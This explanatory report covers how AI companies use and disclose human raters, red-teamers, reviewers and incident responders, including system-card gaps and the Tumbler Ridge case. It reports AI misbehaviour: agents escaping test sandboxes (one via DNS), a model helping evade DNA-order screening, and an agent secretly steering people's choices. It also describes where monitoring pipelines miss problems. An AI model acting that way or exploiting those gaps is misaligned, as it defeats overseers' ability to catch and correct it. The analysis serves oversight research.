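# Disclosure of how AI labs recruit, train and manage their human safety workers

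## Who the safety workers are and why a safety claim depends on them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build large AI models publish a system card with each major model. The card describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. In the card or a separate risk report, the company makes a safety claim, a statement that the model's risk is acceptable, and gives the evidence for it. Much of that evidence comes from people who rate the model's answers during training, attack it in tests, read activity that a filter has flagged, and step in after a model has done something harmful. A safety worker is anyone whose judgement a company relies on in this way, whether an employee, a contractor or a volunteer.

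Outsiders know much less about safety workers than about the models. Four Microsoft researchers complained in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) that the public knows "precious little" about how companies conduct red-teaming, who does it and what psychological harm it causes them.

### Four kinds of work

A rater, also called an annotator or data worker, writes, labels or ranks examples that a company uses to train or test a model. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one such job at OpenAI, based on leaked documents. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's ChatGPT prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of candidate replies. Part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree. OpenAI runs this work separately from its review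 of users who may be planning to hurt others, so the job does not officially count as safety work. It still bears on safety, because contractors are instructed to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame an earlier model's sycophancy for users' suicides.

A red-teamer tries to make a model behave harmfully so that the company can find and fix the fault. Gillespie and colleagues break the task into taking on a persona, such as a harasser or a trafficker, planning how that person might get past the safeguards, and judging whether the output is harmful. The persona can also be innocent. One of their examples is a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. The red-teamer has to know enough about eating disorders to recognise a dangerous answer given in a friendly tone. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure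 in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) sort red-teamers by pay, expertise and tie to the organiser into hired specialists, contractors from outsourcing firms, gig workers paid per task, and unpaid volunteers. Outside organisations also test models. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the independent evaluator METR among its external testers.

A reviewer, or monitor, reads conversations or agent activity flagged as possibly dangerous. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running code and using other software.) The reviewer gets a notification, opens the transcript, and either dismisses the flag as a false alarm or pauses the agent. Company documents gathered in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest that a pause should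 come within 30 minutes.

An incident responder contains, investigates and reports a harmful event after a person or automated system detects it. When an OpenAI agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot, an automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Investigation can take far longer than containment. After several of its models reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, looking for signs of internet access, and notified the parties affected by the incidents it had found.

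### From company to worker

Reviewers and incident responders need access to internal systems, and the examples above come from the companies' own operations. Raters and many red-teamers usually work through intermediaries. The AI company buys work from a vendor, an outside firm or platform that supplies workers. The vendor recruits through its own platform or another firm, and the worker deals only with the platform or firm that recruited them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists Scale AI and Mercor among the vendors that source and supply training data.

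*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, followed a worker it calls Katya down this chain. A company called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting on LinkedIn from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer, and joined several hundred people who were writing sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Other workers later checked the results. Her managers referred to the company that would use the work only as "the client".

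Google's chain of contractors is older and shorter. According to Outlook Business, the engineering firm GlobalLogic has for years supplied "generalist raters" for search results, and in 2023 it added "super raters", including writers and teachers, who review and rewrite the output of Google's AI products.

The workers at the end of these chains have little in common. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes underpaid workers who mostly find tasks as independent "work providers" on sites such as Microworkers and Appen. The workers are also hard to count. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identified 17 firms that do data labelling or content moderation on the continent, and found that outsourcing companies sometimes describe such work only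 as "call centre services".

Information about workers tends to stay with the firm that hired them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that outside vendors vetted them. Anthropic later judged that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the lesser kind of would-be weapon maker it plans for. Outsourcing has also led to lawsuits and leaks, but the more basic problem for a safety claim is that the company making it may not know who did the work.

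### What models do now, and what people still decide

Models have taken over most of the initial review. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, according to figures Pistillo and colleagues collected. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read about one in every one to two million overall. Models also write test material, run attacks and summarise results. Google's Gemini team, for example, uses software to attack Gemini continually in realistic ways, which Google calls automated red teaming.

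In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), a model scored about 350,000 coaching conversations, and human reviewers drew from the ranked pool. The reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Ranking puts their limited attention where it is most useful. But it also makes their view of the system depend on the ranking model, so they will rarely see a problem that the model cannot recognise.

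To check the feedback platforms for misuse, for example, Anthropic ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the eleven months in question, some 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, 92 in all, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Under this procedure, no one would have seen a bad conversation that Sonnet 5 wrongly passed as harmless.

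People still set the broad direction of research and make the large decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues found that chief executives, chief scientists, designated safety officers and committees make those decisions. They doubt that people who sign off on a decision have always used their own judgement, and cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. They give no figure for people without such an agent, so it is hard to tell how much of the 86% was due to persuasion. Zhang and colleagues want people to stay involved in testing, because some harms depend on local context that standardised tools miss. They note that automated moderation took down pictures of breastfeeding and failed to catch hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar.

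### What "no serious flaw found" is worth

When a company reports that its testers found no serious flaws in a model, the value of that result as evidence depends on how good the testers are. Suppose a model has a particular serious flaw and ten testers look for it independently. If each tester has a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that all ten miss it is about 11% (0.8^10). If each has a 5% chance, the chance that all ten miss it is about 60% (0.95^10). If either team missed the flaw, it could truthfully report in a system card that it found nothing.

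How much that sentence should reassure a reader depends on the testers' skill. Suppose testers never report a flaw that isn't there, and the reader initially put the chance that the flaw existed at 50%. A clean result from the better team lowers that chance to about 10%, while one from the weaker team lowers it only to 37%. It would take 44 of the weaker testers to match ten of the better ones, so a head count is of little use without a measure of skill.

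The arithmetic assumes that one tester's failure to find the flaw makes another's failure no more likely. Real teams often break this assumption because their members share an employer, instructions, tools and a deadline, and may also share a background. Gillespie and colleagues write that social media companies which first relied on their own staff to judge harmful content often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. They add that the roughly 50 outside experts who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the industry's name for content policing.

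The effect can be large. If nobody on the team would think to look for half of all serious flaws, and each tester finds each of the other flaws with probability 0.4, the average is still 0.2 per tester. But the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is now just over 50%, compared with 11% in the independent calculation, and hiring more people like them will never bring it below 50%. Dependence can also help. A team that divides the work, with a specialist for each part, can do better than independent testers of the same average skill. In either case, the reader needs to know who was on the team and how it split the work.

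The value of a safety claim also depends on when it is made. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest security-test incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If Anthropic had announced in June that it knew of no such incident, the statement would have been true but almost worthless as evidence that none had occurred.

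### Measures of the workers

The 0.2 and 0.05 above are detection rates, meaning the share of real problems that a worker or team finds. For the two independent teams of ten, the rates are about 89% and 40%. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many problems there were to find. Nobody knows this in ordinary work, so organisations that want the figure plant problems themselves (seeded test items). They also need a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on the automated monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published equivalent for the people behind those monitors.

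Companies can more easily measure inter-rater agreement: how often workers who judge the same item independently reach the same verdict. The raw percentage flatters them when problems are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each flag 10% of items and agree on 90% of all items. By chance alone, both would flag an item 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In a batch of 100 items, each rater flags ten, but they have only five of those in common.

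High agreement does not show that the raters are right. Two people trained on the same mistaken guideline can agree perfectly and miss the same things, and so can two people who secretly put the item to the same chatbot. Several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026). On contested questions, low agreement may just mean that reasonable people differ. Agreement figures therefore need some description of how the raters work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring human oversight does not prove it, and recommends checking correction rates, time spent on reviews and staff training, as well as reading individual cases.

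### Four audiences for disclosure

A company can disclose such facts to the public, a regulator, an auditor or the workers themselves. Anyone can read a system card, including rivals and attackers. A regulator can receive material that is not made public. For example, companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to sharing their safety and security model reports with the EU's AI Office.

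An auditor may see more of the underlying evidence, though the company usually sets the terms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, Anthropic supplied a nonpublic supplement that included an internal review of the report and some internal monitoring results. The public cannot see such evidence and has to trust the auditor's judgement of it.

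When people discuss transparency, workers are the audience they most easily forget. Katya did not know whose model she was training or for what purpose, which makes it hard to judge which mistakes would matter. Rachel Sawyer, a generalist rater on contract for Google, had to work with distressing content without warning and signed no consent form. In remarks reported by Futurism, she said that "neither the job title or description ever mentioned content moderation". Someone who took the job expecting to check facts may have neither the training nor the wish to judge such material, and a reader of the system card would have no way to know this.

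## What companies publish about raters and red-teamers

Early accounts of this work were short but fairly concrete. Gillespie and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic's researchers enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same crowdworkers also judged whether the chatbot's answers were harmful.

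The documents have since become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, runs to more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic describes small groups of experts, sometimes in detail, but says very little about its raters, who far outnumber them.

### Anthropic's statement on crowd workers

The September card has a two-sentence section called "Crowd workers". Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which includes the work of both raters and red-teamers. It says it will use only platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical compensation and are committed to safe workplace practices, wherever the workers are. The platforms must follow Anthropic's "crowd worker wellness standards", which are detailed in its procurement contracts.

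The first sentence is useful because it confirms that people hired through outside platforms supply safety evidence as well as training data. The second is harder to use. Anthropic attaches no figure to "fair", either in dollars an hour or relative to local wages, and does not say whether anyone checks that platforms follow the safe practices they commit to. The wellness standards might limit the hours a person spends reading violent material, or they might only state good intentions. A reader would need to see a contract to find out. The section also omits the names of the platforms, the workers' countries, how anyone selects or trains them, and how many there are, although some 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through such platforms.

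Anthropic's cards now routinely include a statement about crowd workers. It appeared under the same heading in the cards for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Claude Opus 5 in July. The statement had always been in the card's introductory section. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and found no meaningful differences between its introductory section and the earlier versions.

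Anthropic's September card devotes 27 pages to the welfare of the model, and an appendix prints the questions the company asked it in interviews. Anthropic repeated the interviews to see whether the answers were stable and compared the results with those of earlier models. It could study the workers on its data work platforms in much the same way, by putting a fixed set of questions to a sample of them with each release.

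### OpenAI's trainers and testers

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed the sources of its training data, among them information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That sentence told readers nothing about the trainers except that they existed. Nine months later, the corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did not mention trainers. It mentioned diverse datasets, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The change may be simple editing. It does not show that people have left the process, since the leaked Project Lily documents, which came to light in 2026, describe contractors rating ChatGPT's replies.

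The Astra card's safety overview mentions red-teamers briefly. OpenAI credits a programme of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.) It also says that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, some of which came from "adversarial human red-teaming". The source of the requests matters when reading the scores, because a test built from weak attacks makes every model look safer. In a separate article, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol, and again describes the human testing as "internal and external red-teaming".

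OpenAI gives more exact information about its automated testing than about its human testers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. It describes the people who tested the same safeguards as "expert humans and external testers" who used "a diverse set of approaches".

In the Astra card, OpenAI also reports that half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker model it had kept out of Astra's training, so the tests give some idea of how Astra handles an attacker it wasn't trained against. Readers need to know whether human testers' earlier attacks were used in training. If the same red-teamer wrote attacks for last year's training data and this year's test, many of the new attacks will resemble ones the model has already learned to refuse.

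Google calls its AI red team "ethical hackers" and made a short documentary about them, which had more than a million views by 2025, according to Gillespie and colleagues. They point out that most of what the public knows about red-teaming comes from promotional material of this sort. Companies are also hard to compare because they do not all submit the same reports. Stanford CRFM (2025), a university research centre, received reports from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, for the December 2025 edition of its transparency index. It prepared the reports itself for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

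### Fuller accounts of experts

Anthropic says much more about the specialists who test whether its models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For Mythos 5.1, it assembled a panel of experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. Each expert developed a catastrophic scenario with the model and then scored it on two scales, which Anthropic publishes in full. The first measures "uplift", or how much the model helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. The second rates feasibility from 0 to 3. A chart shows each reviewer's rating as a separate dot, so readers can see where reviewers disagreed.

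Two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. Anthropic does not explain the split among the chemists. The third chemist may have known more than the others and noticed flaws in advice that impressed them, or may have set a harder problem. This person may also have been bad at getting useful answers out of a language model, in which case the 0 would reflect the tester's skill more than the model's danger. A line on each reviewer's speciality and experience with such models would help readers choose between these explanations.

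Some of Anthropic's other observations show that the choice of tester matters. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others tended to carry them forward. These errors included quantities off by a factor of ten or more and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic also brought in its own STEM Fellows for the first time, and they found they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. An expert may get more out of a model than a novice would but may also be harder to impress, so it is unclear whether a less expert panel would rate the same model as more or less dangerous.

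Anthropic gives the most detail on a tabletop exercise that it ran with the Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered version of the fungus that causes rice blast. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The same independent graders marked all five plans. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Anthropic agrees with the Frontier Design Group that, in this scenario, the model largely closed the gap in expertise between generalists and specialists.

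Anthropic states how many teams there were, so readers can check how strong this evidence is. Two specialist teams can occupy two of five places in ten ways, so even if they had come first and second, that result would occur by chance one time in ten. An exercise this small could hardly have shown a convincing advantage for specialists on the ranking alone, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the gap has closed. The Frontier Design Group still credits the specialists with a modest edge in spotting fine technical points. For instance, the specialists noticed that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would impose a trade-off, which the model had not flagged.

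The November exercise for Mythos 5.2 was bigger. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the card, 16 participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. Thirteen of the first group and 14 of the second said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, though they had not tried. The graders gave a more informative estimate, that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of its higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this method will give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

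Anthropic also uses human performance as a standard for its models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks questions about laboratory virology, it treats a score as notable if it matches the average of human experts, about 22%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Recruiting somewhat better experts would not have changed the verdict given so wide a margin, but it could if the result were closer. For a task in designing RNA sequences, the comparison group was 57 people "drawn from the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market", whom the company Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018. This description is detailed for a single sentence, but the comparison is complicated because the earliest participants did not have today's AI tools.

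Health tests also need someone to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has separate sections for HealthBench, MentalHealthBench and mental-health tests in which simulated users behave adversarially. What a score means depends partly on how many clinicians worked on the test, which countries they are from and how often they agree. OpenAI could easily add these facts after publication. It revised its Astra card on 22 September, correcting the HealthBench scores after finding a misconfiguration, and noted the correction in a public change log.

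None of the main passages on raters and red-teamers gives a rate of pay or describes any training:

| Company and passage | Number of people | Selection and expertise | Task or instructions | Time | Pay and welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "Crowd workers" section | Not given | Hired through data work platforms | Choosing between answers, safety evaluation, attacks | Not given | "Fair and ethical" pay; wellness standards in contracts |
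| Anthropic, chemical and biological panel | One dot per reviewer's rating in a chart | Defence specialists, virologists, biosecurity experts | Develop a scenario with the model and score it on printed scales | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, tabletop exercise | Five biologists, plus language-model specialists | PhD-level; two teams with plant-disease specialists | Plan a defence against an engineered crop disease | 16 hours | Not given |
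| OpenAI, safety overview for GPT-6 Astra | Not given | "Internal and external" | Jailbreak testing and adversarial requests | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, summary of GPT-5.6 safeguard testing | Not given | "Expert humans and external testers" | "A diverse set of approaches" | Given only for machines | Not given |

### What a headcount or a total of hours can tell

More than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues report that they included security consultants and doctoral students, but also novices and children, because the organisers had deliberately removed technical barriers. Although many kinds of people took part, the large number is poor evidence that any of them tried for long or knew much about the harms in question.

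A company that reports only the total hours of red-teaming leaves out how many people did the work, which affects what they are likely to find. For example, 1,000 hours could mean 100 people working ten hours each or ten people working 100 hours each. If finding a particular flaw takes an unusual idea that one person in 50 would have, the group of 100 has an 87% chance of including such a person, and the group of ten has an 18% chance. But if the flaw appears only after one person has worked for 30 hours, nobody in the larger group will work long enough to find it. Readers need both the number of people and the total hours to work out even the average time per person.

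Hours worked can also exceed hours of useful testing. In the November exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational issues caused by the products and tools they were using, not necessarily by the model's abilities. They presumably spent some of their 16 hours on those issues.

When a company reports what share of its testers held some view, readers can use the number of testers to judge how precise that share is. Seven of the nine participants in the September tabletop exercise said that the task would have been impossible without the model. Even if those nine had been a random sample of similar specialists, the true share could plausibly lie between 40% and 97%. For the 13 out of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario, the range is about 54% to 96%. These results suggest that many such people feel dependent on the model, but they are too imprecise to show that the dependence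 has grown from one version to the next.

Neither number measures how freely the testers could report bad news. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees who do red-teaming usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse the work, and that company norms or non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. Outside experts may receive API credits (free use of the model through the company's programming interface), job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Readers of those results would want to know whether the testers reported to the team responsible for launching the models.

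Companies sometimes mention testers without describing them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic writes that "testers" found the new models to communicate more clearly than older ones. The vague word is adequate for such a minor claim, but it would not be for a claim that nobody found a serious flaw.

### Time before release

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timetable of an outside tester's work. SecureBio, which tests AI models for their potential to help with biological misuse, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November, and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. SecureBio published a summary on 2 December, about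 two weeks after the release.

In that time, SecureBio found that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help users evade the checks that screen orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also uses separate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in SecureBio's test, but this version refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one, then helped with the evasion using methods that could transfer to the dangerous one. After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, but SecureBio argues that the model's training to refuse still matters because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

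The interim report was so valuable because it gave OpenAI 18 days to respond before release. If SecureBio had raised the problem only in its final report, OpenAI would have had four. But SecureBio had just a week between receiving the updated versions and reporting on them. That may be plenty for automated benchmarks, which a team can rerun quickly, but it is tighter for the manual part of the assessment, in which SecureBio's virologists questioned the model themselves. The dates don't show how many hours the virologists spent, or on which version.

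Even a thorough system card can leave that last detail unclear. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that participants in its human-run biological and chemical tests generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse harmful requests. This is reasonable, because refusals would hide the extent of a model's knowledge. Anthropic regards the earlier version as representative of the finished model. It ran its automated tests for the higher biological threshold on the final version. But a few pages earlier, when summarising its conclusions, Anthropic says that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final version. If "section" means the whole chapter, the two statements conflict, and someone who read only the summary would think that the experts had tested the model Anthropic released.

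## What is known about reviewers and incident responders

Much of what is known about the work of reviewers and incident responders comes from accounts that companies gave only after a failure. After a school shooting, OpenAI explained in a letter to a Canadian minister how it handles dangerous users. After its agents broke into another company's systems, it explained how its on-call staff respond to alarms.

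### From automatic flag to police referral

In a letter dated 26 February 2026, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system flags an account and a person then decides whether the user broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI can ban users for breaking the policy, but it reports them to the police only if there are signs of coming violence. Another system looks for banned users who return under new accounts.

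O'Leary discloses the following about each step:

| Step | Who acts | Training or expertise | Authority | Caseload | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Software | Does not apply | Sends accounts to human review | Not given | Not given |
| Human review | Reviewers | Not given | Judge whether the user broke the policy and whether to refer the account | Not given | Not given |
| Difficult cases | Mental health and behavioural experts, with OpenAI staff | Fields only | Experts "help" assess; final say not given | Not given | Not given |
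| Account ban | OpenAI, no role named | Not given | Closes the account | Not given | Not given |
| Referral to police | OpenAI, no role named | Not given, though outside experts helped refine the criteria | Reports an "imminent and credible risk" | Not given | "Expeditiously" in Canada |

Caseload limits how carefully reviewers can read. If 500 accounts a day reach five reviewers who each work eight hours, they have just under five minutes for each account. With 50 accounts a day, they would have 48 minutes. Five minutes may be enough to spot a single explicit threat but not to follow a user's state of mind over several days of conversation.

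The missing deadline is a particular problem for a standard based on imminence. If reviewers take three days to open a conversation, they will read some threats after the planned date. O'Leary also describes referrals to the police only. Regulators learn about moderation in other ways, such as through OpenAI's report under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Flagged traffic does not always reach a reviewer. On the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, the setting that turned off the bioweapon filters also turned off the logging. For eleven months, according to passages from Anthropic's August risk report quoted by The Next Web, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

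Some traffic has no reviewers by design. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it did not monitor use of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work. Claude Gov's users all hold at least a Secret clearance. When a company reports that its reviewers found few dangerous conversations, readers need to know which conversations the reviewers could see.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some of the employees wanted to contact the police, according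 to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI banned the account that month.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life, the German broadcaster DW reports. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that 27 people were injured. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. It reported that account to police too.

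OpenAI says that what it could see in June 2025 did not meet its threshold for a referral, but sources word that threshold differently. The Standard quotes a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", O'Leary writes of "credible and imminent planning", and Edelson quotes "an imminent and credible risk". A believable plan with no date would meet the "or" wording but not the "and" wording. "Risk" is also broader than "plan", since a person can be dangerous before working out the details. Reviewers using different versions could reach opposite decisions about the same messages.

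O'Leary refers to the people who made the decision only as "we". She does not say what their jobs or training were, how long they took to decide, or whether any had assessed threats of violence before. The reported disagreement suggests that some staff recognised the danger, and that the outcome depended on the standard and on who had the authority to apply it. Better training for the reviewers might not have changed the outcome if management would still have overruled them. A company's account of its reviewers therefore needs to include what happens when they disagree with their managers.

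By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria. Experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped it decide when a conversation should lead to a referral, and some of them now help with difficult cases. The criteria now account for users who may be about to commit violence but never discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary says that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June account. She promises a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds for automatic flags.

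O'Leary dates the work with the experts only to "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have brought this case to the police in time. She does not mention any such review. It would be an obvious step whenever a company loosens its criteria, since the people it decided not to report may still pose a risk.

OpenAI defends itself partly on privacy grounds. O'Leary points out that hundreds of millions of people use its products, the vast majority of them responsibly. OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail, according to Edelson, that referring users to police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

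The worry about false alarms is reasonable. Suppose 10,000 accounts reach human review in a year, and ten of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. If reviewers recognise 80% of the attackers and wrongly refer 2% of everyone else to the police, the police will visit eight attackers and about 200 other people. If looser criteria raise those rates to 90% and 5%, the police will visit one more attacker and about 300 more people who would have hurt nobody. Some of those visits could help a person in crisis, but others could do harm. OpenAI knows how many accounts reach its reviewers and how many it refers, so it could replace these invented figures with real ones.

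OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The article alleges that ChatGPT taught her to get around OpenAI's safeguards. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the article does not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports the Canadian government's response and says the article's author was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered another media report,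 which alleged that ChatGPT had also advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack.

If some of those exchanges took place on the second account, the failure was different from the one in June, when people read the messages and decided not to call the police. O'Leary describes no human review of the second account before the attack, so reviewers may never have had the chance to decide. OpenAI now faces multiple lawsuits over the shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), which may reveal more about both accounts.

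### People who watch AI agents inside the companies

AI companies also have to watch the agents they use internally, where the person who notices a problem is often an ordinary employee using the model for other work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic counted on employees to report surprising behaviour through a thumbs-down button and internal chat channels, and said they were especially likely to do so in the first days of using a new model. Such reporting can work well for behaviour strange enough to notice, but it gives little assurance about a model that causes harm while appearing to do its job.

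Employees also approve some of the commands that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proposes to run. Anthropic acknowledged that this check is weak. Almost none of these reviews turn up anything malicious, so employees tend not to be very cautious. Most also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Counting every approval as human oversight would therefore exaggerate how much checking people do.

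In addition to the employees, a model supervised the agent, examining at least 10% of its code edits and commands for more than 90% of staff. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded common kinds of false alarm, and a third summarised the remaining flags. A researcher in AI control (the study of how to use models safely even if they cannot be trusted) read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

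Anthropic reported that the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and 98% to 100% of two smaller sets supplied by outside researchers. It also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include bad behaviour. That result is encouraging, but with only five transcripts, the true detection rate could be as low as 48%.

These figures cover only one stage. For a person to catch a problem, the supervisor has to flag it, the second model has to keep it, the summary or the researcher's selection has to include it, and the researcher has to recognise it. If each stage independently succeeded 90% of the time, people would still miss about a third of problems. Anthropic had not tested the second model in this way and published no success rate for the researcher.

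The share of flags that people read in full has probably fallen since, from one in 500 (20 transcripts out of 10,000 flags) to about one in 2,000 by the later figures (roughly 50 out of 100,000 a week). The comparison is rough, because Anthropic may have counted flags differently and the summaries cover many more transcripts than anyone reads in full.

Staff do not always investigate the oddities they find in depth. Anthropic said it was more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem and less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well these investigations caught a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. It expected them to catch blatant cases but said they might miss subtle ones.

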